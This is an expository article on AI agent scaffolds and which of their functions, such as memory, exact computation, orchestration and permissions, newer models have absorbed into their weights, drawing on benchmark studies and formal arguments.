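# Functions that AI systems still keep outside the trained model: memory, learning, exact computation and coordination

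## What is a scaffold, and which of its functions have models taken over?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps and uses a language model to choose each step. It consists of the model and a scaffold. The model is a set of weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how it turns input text into output text. The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the ordinary software that calls the model, feeds it text, runs its tools and stores its files. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds for programming.

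Developers wrote much of this software to make up for things that earlier models did badly, and later models often do those things without help. In *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Anthropic's guide for developers, Lance Martin treats the parts of a scaffold as assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and advises developers to retest those assumptions whenever a more capable model appears. Some of these assumptions no longer hold, and working out which ones requires a closer look at what a scaffold does at each step.

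### One task through the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Codex assembles a long prompt for the model, with general instructions, a list of the available tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), a note on which folders the model may write to, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's request.

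The model then outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the model outputs a call for the shell command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so Codex runs it, adds the call and the printed text to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The README is now part of the input, so the model's next output can be a call for a command that edits it. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model outputs a message with no tool call, such as a note that the diagram is in place. A single request can take hundreds of cycles.

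A model retains no information between calls. A call does not change its weights, so the next prompt has to include any information about earlier steps that the model is to use. Anthropic explains that, with its models, the scaffold has to package the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions again at every turn. OpenAI offers an option that stores the conversation on its servers, so the scaffold has less to send, but the model still receives the history as input. Codex does not use this option, partly because some customers do not allow OpenAI to retain their data.

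If the opening prompt is *p* tokens long (tokens are the short chunks of text that models read and write) and each step adds *t* more, then resending everything at each step means that *n* calls send *np* + *tn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in all, a total that grows with the square of the number of steps. Vendors offset some of this with caching, which reuses the computation for any part of the prompt that exactly repeats the start of an earlier one. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured opening prompts of 16,600 tokens for Claude Code, 7,000 for the open-source scaffold OpenCode, and 800 for mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately bare scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. A short opening prompt does not guarantee a low total, though. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, needing 141 steps where Claude Code needed 104.

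A model can also read only a limited amount of text at one time, including its own earlier output. A long job can exceed this limit, called the context window. Most scaffolds respond with compaction: they replace the long history with a summary written by the model, which then continues from the summary. Mini-SWE-agent does not compact, so it stops when the window is full. In one of Liu and Han's runs, this ended 11 of 45 attempts, compared with at most one for the scaffolds that compact, although most of the 11 were on tasks that the other scaffolds also failed.

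### What counts as absorption

Absorption means that a trained model takes over a function that scaffold code performed for earlier models, and performs it without special scaffold code. Other changes are easy to mistake for absorption.

Compaction in Codex shows how a function can become automatic for the user without moving into the model. At first the user had to type a command, and Codex then asked the model for a summary under special instructions. OpenAI later built a service on its own servers that compacts conversations, and Codex now calls it automatically once a conversation passes a set length. The user no longer has to type the command, but code still checks the length and replaces the history. OpenAI moved the function into its product, which is a commercial decision about where software runs and little evidence of what the weights can do.

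In late 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from software projects, using only a shell and a simple file editor. In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% of 391 tasks from the same set, with the hardest 45 excluded, using mini-SWE-agent and only a shell. The later model needs less help deciding which commands to type. It still needs the shell because, although a model can learn to choose commands, they have to be run on a computer outside the model.

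### Three functions that models took over

Step-by-step reasoning is the oldest example of a scaffold function that models have taken over. In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt contained worked examples or an instruction to think step by step, and developers added such instructions to their software. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes) to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Other companies released similar models, and the instructions became mostly unnecessary for models of this kind.

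*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tested when a model can take over a scaffold's function by training small models on transcripts of what a scaffolded model had done. On competition mathematics, a scaffold that called a model of 1.7 billion parameters 85 times and merged the attempts reached 43.6%. The same model, trained on the transcripts and answering in one go, reached only about 36%, but a model of 4 billion parameters closed the gap. On modular arithmetic, a model trained to write longer chains of reasoning matched and then overtook a scaffold that ran a search around a model with shorter chains. On strings of nested brackets, the scaffold was very simple: it deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error and let the model try again. A model of unchanged size matched it, at least on strings like those it had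 trained on. In these experiments, then, a function moved into the model when the model was larger, when it wrote more before answering, or when the scaffold was simple enough to imitate. These were small models that learned by imitation, and o1-style training works differently, so the results are only suggestive for large commercial models.

The second case is more recent and much narrower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, tended to finish its work too early as it neared what it treated as the end of its context window. In a March 2026 post, *Harness design for long-running application development*, Anthropic calls this "context anxiety" and reports that compaction did not fix it, because a model working from a summary is still continuing the same long session. Anthropic therefore added context resets, in which the scaffold cleared the window, started a fresh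 run, and gave it a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. This worked, but it required more tokens and code and added delay.

Anthropic dropped the resets with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The March post describes the habit as largely removed, and Martin's guide, published a month later, describes it as gone. Neither gives a measured rate, so "largely removed" is the safer description. The new model no longer needed the resets, which had compensated for a quirk of its predecessor, but its context window was still limited, and compaction stayed in place.

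Anthropic's third case concerns sprints, in which an agent builds an application one feature at a time. Anthropic had set up three agents to build whole applications from a one-line request: a planner that wrote a full specification, a generator that wrote the code in sprints, and an evaluator that tried out the result. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on what would count as finished. The first test, with Opus 4.5, was a program for making retro video games. The planner produced 16 features in ten sprints, and the result was a playable game. A single agent without the scaffold cost less than a twentieth as much, but the characters in the game maker it built did not respond to the controls.

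Anthropic then tried to simplify the scaffold. Its first attempt removed many parts at once and didn't match the original. Because it was unclear which parts had mattered, Anthropic switched to removing one component at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, in February 2026, and Anthropic removed the sprints first. Without them, the generator worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program. The entire run took about four hours and cost about $124.

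When Anthropic simplified the scaffold, it kept the planner and the evaluator separate from the generator. It kept the planner because without it the generator started coding at once and built something less ambitious. The evaluator now runs at the end of the build, for work at the edge of what the model could do reliably.

The sprint case is decent but loosely controlled evidence of absorption. Anthropic changed the model and the test application along with the scaffold, and it judged the results largely by using them. It does not report the most useful comparison, which is Opus 4.6 building the same program with and without sprints.

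### How to test for absorption

The removal test makes that missing comparison. The tester runs one model on a set of tasks, removes a single component of the scaffold, runs the same tasks again and compares the success rates. Let *g*(*M*) be the success rate of model *M* with the component minus its success rate without it. If newer models have absorbed the component's function, *g* should be clearly above zero for an older model and close to zero for a newer one. The older model's result is needed because *g* would also be zero for the newer model if the component had never helped any model.

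A scaffold effect close to zero is hard to establish because results vary even between identical runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the pass/fail result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as switching scaffolds. Switching models changed 26%. A test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

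They also removed parts of Claude Code while it ran Claude Opus 5. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the shell, and reverting to a year-old version each left the model within one task of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45. This result is consistent with the model having taken over the functions of those parts, but with only 45 tasks it might also reflect a moderate loss. To call it absorption, one would want to see the same changes lower an older model's score.

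Whether a model seems to need its scaffold can also depend on working conditions. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens and added scaffold code that shortened old tool results and responded when the work stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Anyone who removed that code under those conditions would conclude that the model badly needed it. When the model has ample context, scaffold code can hurt performance instead, as happened in a larger study of September 2026.

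In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, the richer scaffold. The tasks were 300 bug repairs from SWE-bench Pro, 70 ProgramBench tasks that require writing an entire program from scratch, and 54 mixed jobs from GitTaskBench. On bug repair, the richer scaffold mattered less as models improved. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek, the lead was small for the weakest model, larger in the middle of the range, and almost zero for the strongest, at 34.3% against 33.7%. Hu and colleagues found the same trend in public leaderboard results, where the scaffold OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

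These numbers fit the idea that newer models can now do part of what a rich scaffold did for older ones, but how strongly they support it is less clear. On 300 tasks, 2.67 points is eight tasks, and Hu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so some of the narrowing could be luck. They also suggest that developers may have trained some of these models specifically on such bug-repair tasks, which could shrink the scaffold's lead there without any general gain in ability. The pattern reversed on the two more open-ended benchmarks, where weaker models gained little from OpenCode and only the stronger ones made use of its extra features.

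For the second half of the study they started from mini-SWE-agent and added one component at a time, on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. This is a removal test run backwards. The changes in score, in percentage points:

| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents specialised for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
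| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

An explicit to-do list brought small gains, while subagents with general roles such as "architecture design" worsened results. The loss from compression is the counterpart to Lewis's result. The budget here was 350,000 tokens, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the shortened history dropped requirements the model still needed. Two strong models of 2026 thus gained from some scaffold parts and did worse with others, which illustrates how unevenly models take over scaffold functions. Anthropic came to a similar view from practice. It expects better models to change which combinations of scaffold parts are useful, but not to shrink the overall range of useful combinations.

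### Models that grew up in one scaffold

The biggest problem for all such tests is that developers often train a model in the same scaffold they later test it in. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, studied open coding models, whose training examples come mostly from OpenHands. One of them, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, solves 49.7% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but only 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Another fell from 52.6% to 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode could not parse its tool-call format.

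This makes the removal test harder to interpret. A model may do worse without a component because the component's function still lies outside the weights, or only because the model was trained with the component present. In the second case, different training could remove the dependence.

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the variation between scaffolds to training, because the original models vary less. That is true in percentage points but less clear in proportion. The original Qwen3-32B drops from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a relative loss of 72%, compared with 59% for the Nebius model. A bare scaffold seems to hurt weaker models whatever their training, and Hu and colleagues saw the same with the Qwen models on bug repair.

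Training in several scaffolds is the obvious remedy, but the results so far are mixed. In *Orchard* (2026), an open-source project for training agents, a model that learned from examples in two scaffolds scored between 45.0% and 64.3% across three, while a rival trained in only one produced no valid output in the others. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in four scaffolds. It gained less than one point on average, and its scores in the best and worst scaffolds still differed by 7.13 points. But it solved under a tenth of the tasks in any scaffold, so its results are a poor guide to the strongest models.

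For closed models, the best evidence comes from Liu and Han. If training had tied Claude Opus 5.5 closely to Claude Code, it should do worse in other scaffolds. On the 45 hard tasks, it passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, but the difference was not statistically significant after their correction. This is only one model, but the confound looks much smaller here than among the open models.

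### The functions that remain

Four functions still lie at least partly outside the weights. Persistent memory makes information from one session available in a later one. Scaffolds store that information in files or databases because the model starts each session unchanged. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so whatever an agent learns has to be saved in notes or tools. For exact computation, the model writes a program, an ordinary computer runs it, and the scaffold returns the result. Orchestration divides a job among several model runs, often subagents with their own context windows, and combines their results.

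## What would make a function impossible to move into the weights?

Better training might move some parts of the four remaining functions into the weights, but other parts may have to stay outside however the model is trained. Each function can be divided into a decision and a substrate. The decision is a choice, such as what to save, when to run code or which task to delegate. The substrate is what carries out that choice, such as a disk, a processor or a second running copy of the model.

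Suppose an agent orders stock for a shop and keeps notes in a text file on the shop's computer. On Monday a supplier emails that deliveries will now come on Thursdays, and the model outputs a command to add this to the file. In a new session on Wednesday, it outputs a command to open the file before placing an order. An older model might have needed scaffold code for both steps, such as one rule that requests a summary at the end of every session and another that pastes the file into every prompt. Training can make both rules unnecessary, because a model can learn from examples which facts to save and when to look them up. Those decisions then move into the weights, but the file stays on the disk. If someone deletes it, even a perfectly trained model may plan for the wrong day.

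In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Malach, Saremi and colleagues trained Mamba, a type of model whose working memory has a fixed size, to add numbers by writing to and reading from an external memory. The training examples had at most five digits, but the trained model could add numbers of 1,000 digits. Training had put the procedure for using the memory into the weights, while the digits were kept in the external memory. *TInR* (2026) trains knowledge of a large set of tools into the weights instead of describing them in the prompt, though the tools still run outside the model.

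### Five reasons to stay outside

A function, or at least its substrate, could remain outside the weights for five reasons. Some are logical, and others depend on how people currently build and run models.

| Reason | Test | Logic or present practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Later information: the function needs facts that arose after training | Imagine two worlds that differ only in such a fact. Should the answers differ? | Logic while the weights stay fixed, but keeping them fixed is practice |
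| Capacity: the storage or computation exceeds what the model holds | Count the bits or steps that the function needs and compare them with the model's | Logic for a given model, but the size of models is practice |
| Action: the function must change something in the world | Would the job be unfinished if the model had only produced the right text? | Logic |
| Separateness: the function works because the model does not control it | Would it lose its value if the same weights performed it? | Logic once someone wants the separation |
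| Cost: the outside version is only cheaper | Would anyone keep it outside if training and computing were free? | Practice |

A function can stay outside the weights for several of these reasons at once. The shop's notebook is cheap, but a much stronger reason to keep it is that it holds facts that arose after training.

### Facts that arose after training

A model whose weights *w* stay fixed after training gives each possible answer to a context *c* with a probability that depends only on *w* and *c*. Suppose two worlds are identical until training ends, after which a supplier picks Thursday in one and Friday in the other. The weights are then the same in both worlds. If the context is also the same, with no note or email revealing the choice, the model answers "Thursday" with the same probability *p* in both. It is right with probability *p* in the Thursday world and at most 1 − *p* in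 the Friday world, so its average accuracy over the two cannot exceed one half. This limit applies to any model with fixed weights, however large or well trained.

The proof shows that something has to make the context differ between the two worlds. That doesn't have to be a notebook, because the shopkeeper could type in the delivery day every morning.

A fact's date does not determine whether the weights can contain it. A firm's internal price list may be older than the model, but if the training data never included it, the weights would be the same whatever the prices were, and the proof still applies. The weekday of 1 January 2030 lies in the future but follows from calendar rules that a model can learn, so it is the same in all possible worlds that match up to the end of training. Predictable facts are harder to classify. A model may guess correctly that a supplier will keep its usual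 delivery day, but it would make the same guess if the supplier had changed the day, so a correct answer is not enough to show that the model has the information.

The proof fails once someone updates the weights. If a nightly training run includes the day's emails, the two worlds have different weights by the next morning, and the model could answer correctly in both with an empty context. The proof therefore shows only that later facts have to come in through the context while the weights stay fixed. How well weight updates would work in place of notes has to be tested by experiment. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models trained on repeated statements of a new fact were much less able to apply it, or combine it with other facts, than models trained on varied examples.

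*Externalise the Memory* (2026), a pre-registered study of an embodied agent, compared memory kept outside the weights with memory trained into them. A student model that could search a fixed store of past experience succeeded in 49% of trials, against 49.3% for the teacher model with its own memory. When the experimenters instead trained the student to hold the benefit of that memory in its weights, its success fell to the level of an agent without memory. The teacher without memory had succeeded in 22 of 100 trials. The comparison is rough because these groups did not face matched trials, and the failure of one training method does not show that others would fail. Still, the result suggests that moving memory into the weights is difficult at present, even where it is logically possible.

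### What a finite model can hold

The capacity argument relies on counting, and the answer depends on what one counts. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the argument for recurrent models. These models, such as Mamba, read text one token at a time and carry forward an internal state of fixed size. A state of *B* bits can take at most 2ᴮ different values.

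Zubić and colleagues therefore treat the model as a finite-state controller, a machine with a finite set *S* of states and a rule that sets the next state as each input symbol arrives. Once the input ends, the current state determines whether the machine outputs a symbol, sends a command to a tool, or halts. Further rules update the state after each output and each reply from the tool.

A finite tool has a finite set *M* of possible memory contents, a finite list of commands and a finite list of replies. Given contents *m* and a command *d*, a fixed rule determines the new contents *m*′ and the reply *r*. In one example in the paper, the memory is a single bit that records whether the input contained an odd number of ones, and the controller can query or flip it.

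A tool of this kind can always move inside the controller. A standard way to combine two finite machines is to build a new controller whose state is a pair (*s*, *m*), where *s* is the old controller's state and *m* is the tool's contents. Where the old controller would send command *d*, the new one uses the tool's rule to compute the tool's new contents *m*′ and its reply *r*. It then moves to the pair (*s*′, *m*′), where *s*′ is the state the old controller would have entered on receiving *r*. The new controller produces the same outputs as the old one at every step without contacting a tool.

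The new controller has roughly |*S*| × |*M*| states. Recording which of *N* states a machine is in takes log₂ *N* bits, so moving the tool inside adds at most ⌈log₂ |*M*|⌉ + O(1) bits, where the brackets mean rounding up and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with the tool's memory. The one-bit tool adds about one bit. A 1 GB store holds 8 billion bits, so it has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible contents. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 8 billion, so the model needs as much additional internal state as the store had memory.

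A recurrent model that kept all of an agent's notes internally would need room for them in its state, the working memory it rewrites at every token. The weights would hold only the rules for reading and changing the notes. The state ordinarily disappears when a run ends, so the agent would still need a disk to save it between sessions.

The construction requires the tool to have finite rules for reading the input and replying to commands, as well as finite memory. Without finite rules, a tool with one bit of memory could record whether the input is a program that eventually halts, which no algorithm can determine for all programs.

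Zubić and colleagues then replace the finite tool with an unlimited tape. The controller can read the current cell, write to it, or move one cell left or right. This is enough to simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. The controller stores the simulated machine's current state *q* and reads the symbol on the tape. The table gives a new state, a symbol to write and a direction to move, and the controller applies these and repeats the cycle. It needs internal memory only for the state, the last symbol and the next step in the cycle, which takes O(log |*Q*| + log |*Γ*|) bits for a machine with |*Q*| states and |*Γ*| tape symbols. Such controllers are therefore Turing-complete, meaning that for any computation a program can perform, some controller can perform it, given enough time and tape. Without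 a tool, a controller can solve only those yes/no problems that need a fixed amount of memory however long the input is.

Comparing two strings is a problem of the harder kind. The controller reads a string *u* of *n* bits, a separator and a second string *v* of *n* bits, and must determine whether the strings are equal. Since there are 2ⁿ possible first strings, a controller with fewer than 2ⁿ states must end up in the same state after reading two different strings, *u* and *u*′. If *u* follows the separator, the controller gives the same answer in both cases, although it should answer "equal" after *u* and "different" after *u*′. This is the two-worlds argument again, with the internal state in place of the weights and context. For *n* = 20, the controller needs at least 1,048,576 states. With a tape, a single controller can compare strings of any length by checking them bit by bit.

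Telling apart the million states this task requires takes only 20 bits. The number of states grows exponentially with the length of the string, but the number of bits grows only linearly, so any practical model has more than enough state for strings this short. Tasks of this kind become a problem when the strings are very long, or when one fixed model has to handle every length.

Another of the paper's results also depends on what is counted. A model with a tape can simulate any Turing machine with *B* states using O(log *B*) bits of internal state. Without a tape, a model that must carry out an arbitrary table of *B* states in a single exact update per symbol may need *B* − 1 separate numbers in its state. The O(log *B*) figure excludes the tape and also the machine's description, which the controller copies from the fixed parameters onto the tape. Zubić and colleagues say that the tape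 moves the working memory elsewhere but does not eliminate it.

### From the theorem to real agents

Every real disk is finite, unlike an unlimited tape. If its commands are finite too, the product construction applies to it, and a large enough recurrent model could in principle do without it. The theorem therefore implies that replacing a real tool would take a larger model, but it doesn't prove that replacing one is impossible.

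It also concerns exact expressivity, meaning what a model can compute with perfectly chosen weights, which training might never find. Malach and colleagues address part of this gap. They prove that models with fixed memory must fail, beyond some level of difficulty, at any task where the number of likely answers keeps growing, even if they write out their reasoning or make a single tool call. With repeated calls and suitable training examples, a simple learning method can succeed at every length. But the examples have to show the right memory operations for the task, so someone must already know how to solve it. In practice, the models also extrapolated much less on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle than on addition.

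The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, the design behind most large language models. At each step, a transformer can read its whole context, including its own earlier output. The context therefore works like a tape that the model can read anywhere but extend only at the end, until the window is full. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that an unaided language model can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine. But the argument assumes an unlimited chain of reasoning, which would outgrow any context window.

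Once the text no longer fits in the model's context window, something has to choose which part the model reads next. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, call this the context manager and show that the system's computational power depends on it. If the context manager replaces old text with summaries, as compaction does, the system has a constant amount of working space however long the input is. If it slides the window along the text and adds each new token at the end, the working space grows in proportion to the input. If it can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete with any model, even a useless one. We may therefore learn very little about an agent's weights from a proof that the agent is Turing-complete.

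Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had guarded against this problem. He connected Google's model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external dictionary of names and values, and restricted the connecting software to simple operations such as matching text patterns. The model acted as the processor by following a set of written prompts, and the dictionary served as memory. He showed that the pair could simulate a 15-state, two-symbol universal Turing machine without any change to the weights. Without the dictionary, the model can read only strings of limited length, so it is equivalent to a finite-state machine.

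Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) extend the negative result to transformers in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that no single transformer with fixed weights and finite precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its steps. The limit comes from rounding. When the text is long enough, the numbers that encode a token's position start to repeat, and some of the attention that the model gives to earlier tokens rounds to zero. The limit does not apply to a loop in which finite-precision transformers make one small step at a time and save the result in an outside memory.

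The paper also tested the idea on 1,300 expressions with up to 30 operations. One model call picked the next operation, another computed it, and ordinary software wrote the result back into the expression without doing any arithmetic. At 30 operations, this loop beat a single answer from the same model by 23 percentage points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air. On short expressions it sometimes did worse, because each extra call is another chance for an error. Over the whole set, the loop cut GLM4.5-air's mathematical errors from 341 to 126 but raised its formatting and length failures from 11 to 90. This is good evidence that outside memory helps these models. However, none of them is near the current frontier, and 30 operations is far short of the lengths at which the proof applies, so a stronger model might well manage the same expressions alone.

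### Acting on the world

In the Codex example, the agent first printed a README and then edited it. The edit is an action, because even if the model had output a flawless new version of the file, some software would still have had to change the file on the disk. The same is true of sending an email or paying a supplier. Training can improve the choice of action, but weights only turn input into output, so it is logically impossible for them to carry the action out.

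Printing the README is different, because the user wants no change in the world. The agent needs the text, and the command brings this later information into the context. Running a program is harder to classify, because people do it for several purposes. A program that moves files changes the world. If the program runs a project's tests, the result depends on the files and software versions on that machine, which the model may have no other way of knowing. But if it only multiplies two numbers from the prompt, the context already contains everything needed for the answer, and a model that could reliably work out the product would not need the processor. The only reasons to run that program outside the model are capacity and cost.

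### Functions that have to be separate

Some functions are useful only because the model does not control them. Permissions are the clearest example in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers divide work between models and the software around them. Agents like Codex run each task in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own copy of the files and restricted network access. Claude Code offers permission modes that range from free action to asking the user before every tool call. An organization can also set rules that individual projects cannot override.

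A developer could instead train the model to respect these limits, but Zhou and colleagues point out that training shapes behaviour probabilistically, while an outside constraint enforces its rule every time. If a trained model attempted a forbidden deletion once in every 10,000 opportunities, a million opportunities would lead to about 100 attempts, all of which a scaffold without the delete permission would block. However, the outside rule depends on its author foreseeing the ways the model could cause harm. If it blocks the delete command but allows overwriting, the model can still destroy the data.

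Independent checking is harder to classify. When a second run of the same model reviews the first run's work, both have the same weights, so given identical contexts they would assign the same probability to each answer. Any independence must come from a difference in context. The evaluator in Anthropic's application builder had a different context because it tried out the finished program and learned how it behaved. If a reviewer only rereads the same text with the same weights, separating the two runs adds little, and one longer run might replace both.

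Separate storage also gives people more control over information. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, finds that memory inside the model can save retrieval work but makes it harder to trace information to its source or delete it precisely. With a separate file, a shop that has to erase a customer's address can remove one line. A model could in principle have an equally erasable part, and researchers have already built a fixed-size pool of memory into a transformer, so this advantage comes from how models are built today. But if such a part had its own procedures for writing, reading and undoing changes, it would be debatable whether the memory had moved into the weights or was still a separate store, now placed inside the model.

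### When outside is only cheaper

A function can be too big for one model's weights but merely expensive to train into another's. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a Spanish-language cybersecurity model with only 42 million parameters, which looks up known software vulnerabilities in outside databases. It is far too small to memorize the US National Vulnerability Database. A frontier model could in principle memorize it, but there would still be reason to use a lookup, partly because of the cost of training and partly because the database changes faster than anyone retrains the model.

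*T1* (2025), which studies small models that use tools to check answers, quantifies how much a tool reduces what a model must memorize. In a simplified task of verifying whether *a* + *b* = *c*, a near-optimal learner without a tool has to memorize an amount of information that grows with the cube of the problem's size, but it has to memorize none if it can use a tool that checks sums. The bound seems to apply to a learner that treats addition as a table of unrelated facts. A model that had learned to add digit by digit would not need such a table, so the result is a weak argument that checking sums must stay outside the model.

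A cost that grows with the number of users can still keep a function out of the weights. One set of weights commonly serves millions of people, as Zhou and colleagues note, and it cannot hold a separate history for each of them. A company could in theory train and store a different version for every customer, but a text file does the same job for almost nothing. For most companies, that difference in cost makes separate versions effectively impossible.

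Zhou and colleagues treat the question as a choice of where to put each function, and they weigh four considerations. The first is how often the information changes. A team can correct an outside store at once, while retraining is slow and may damage other abilities. They would leave stable capacities such as language understanding and common-sense inference in the weights. The second is reuse. Several agents can share a written procedure kept outside the model, although a one-off task may not justify writing one. The third is the need to inspect, approve or reverse what an agent does, which is another reason to keep a function outside. The fourth is speed and simplicity, which are reasons to use the weights, because every lookup takes time and every retrieved document uses up context and may distract the model.

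These are mostly practical considerations, so they can change. Zhou and colleagues expect the boundary to move in both directions. A model that reliably produces well-formed output needs less code to check its format, and one with a longer effective context may need only a simpler memory system. But richer scaffolds also require models to follow their formats and work within their permission checks. The review is based on current designs and does not measure how far any function has moved. Its advice can help developers decide where to put a function today, but a developer's choice to keep a function outside the model is not evidence that it could never move into the weights.

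## Why is memory between sessions still kept outside the model?

As long as the weights stay fixed, new information, such as the supplier's email, has to be stored outside the model to last from one session to the next. Developers have built this memory in several ways, which differ mainly in how many choices they leave to the model.

### How memory products work

The simplest design is a saved profile. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to remember that she is vegetarian. The model writes a short note, and software stores it under her account and adds it to the prompt in later sessions, where the model reads it like any other text. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, OpenAI launched this feature in April 2024, and at first it relied on strong cues, such as a direct request to remember something. The notes also became less relevant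 over time. Over the next year, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which reviews many past conversations and extracts information that the user never asked ChatGPT to save.

In June 2026 OpenAI released a new version of this process, which writes a summary that the user can read and correct, and revises its memories as time passes. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* quotes OpenAI's example, in which "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The system now makes many of the choices about what to save, most of which users once made themselves. Software still has to store the summary and put it into the model's context.

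A profile has to be short, because it takes up room in every prompt. For longer histories, developers keep the notes in a database and retrieve only a few at a time. Software computes an embedding for each note, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding too and copies the notes with the closest embeddings into the prompt. In Mem0, an open-source system of this kind, a model extracts facts from the conversation and decides for each whether to add a note, update or delete an old one, or do nothing. The model controls what the notes contain but not which ones it reads, because a fixed similarity rule selects them. If a shopkeeper asks whether she can promise fresh bread on Wednesday, the rule could miss a note about Thursday deliveries because the two texts have little in common.

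ChatGPT can also draw on a user's past chats. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT looks for such context only when it is likely to improve the answer. "ChatGPT" could mean the model, the software around it or both, so the page doesn't show how much of the decision to look is made by the model.

A third design uses files, like the shop's notebook. The model chooses the file names, what to write and when to look something up, while the software only runs the commands and stores the folder. Anthropic built its memory tool this way, from the same shell and text editor that its models use for programming. This design removes the similarity rule, but the model has to open the right file.

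In compaction, the model writes a summary of the session so far, but the software usually decides when. The summary mainly helps a long session continue. A later session can use it only if it is saved in a file or database, like any other note.

The most unusual design, from *Cartridges* (2025), stores numbers instead of text. When a transformer reads a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses again when it processes later tokens. Software normally saves them in a KV cache to avoid computing them twice. The cache for a long document is large, so *Cartridges* proposes replacing it with a much smaller one that developers train in advance.

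A Cartridge stores a key and a value of *d* numbers each for *p* positions in each of the model's *L* layers, or 2 × *L* × *p* × *d* numbers in total. An ordinary cache needs one position for every token of the document. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) reports a compression of 10 to 100 times, so a manual of 100,000 tokens would need between 1,000 and 10,000 positions. To train a Cartridge, software cuts the document into pieces, and the model writes questions and answers about each piece. The model then processes this material twice, once with the piece in its context and once with only the Cartridge. Training adjusts the Cartridge to reduce the KL divergence between the two runs, which measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. The model's weights stay frozen.

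In later sessions, software loads the Cartridge before the prompt. It can load several together, even if developers trained them separately. The method is most efficient when users ask about the same documents repeatedly. *Cartridges* describes long-term memory for chatbots only as a possible future use.

Cartridges are a borderline case because their numbers come from training, as weights do, but sit in a separate file that software can load for one user and leave out for the next. The model has very little control over what they store. It writes the practice questions, but a developer picks the documents, and the training process determines which details survive. Unlike with a text note, nobody can open the file and correct a line.

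### Choosing what to remember

Anthropic's April 2026 guide compares three of its models on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, with compaction turned on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic takes this as evidence that its models have become better at choosing what to remember.

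The vendor is reporting on its own products. The comparison also doesn't separate search ability from summary quality, so a model that searches better would score higher even if its summaries were no better. The flat result for Sonnet 4.5 is more informative than the rise between models, because a model whose summaries drop what it has found would gain little from a larger budget. A cleaner test would have Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 each continue from the other's summaries.

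Anthropic also tested a memory folder on BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of the benchmark, this time comparing the same model with and without the folder. Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.2% with the folder and 60.4% without it, a gap of 6.8 points. Because the test covers only one model, it cannot show whether newer models need the folder less or make better use of it.

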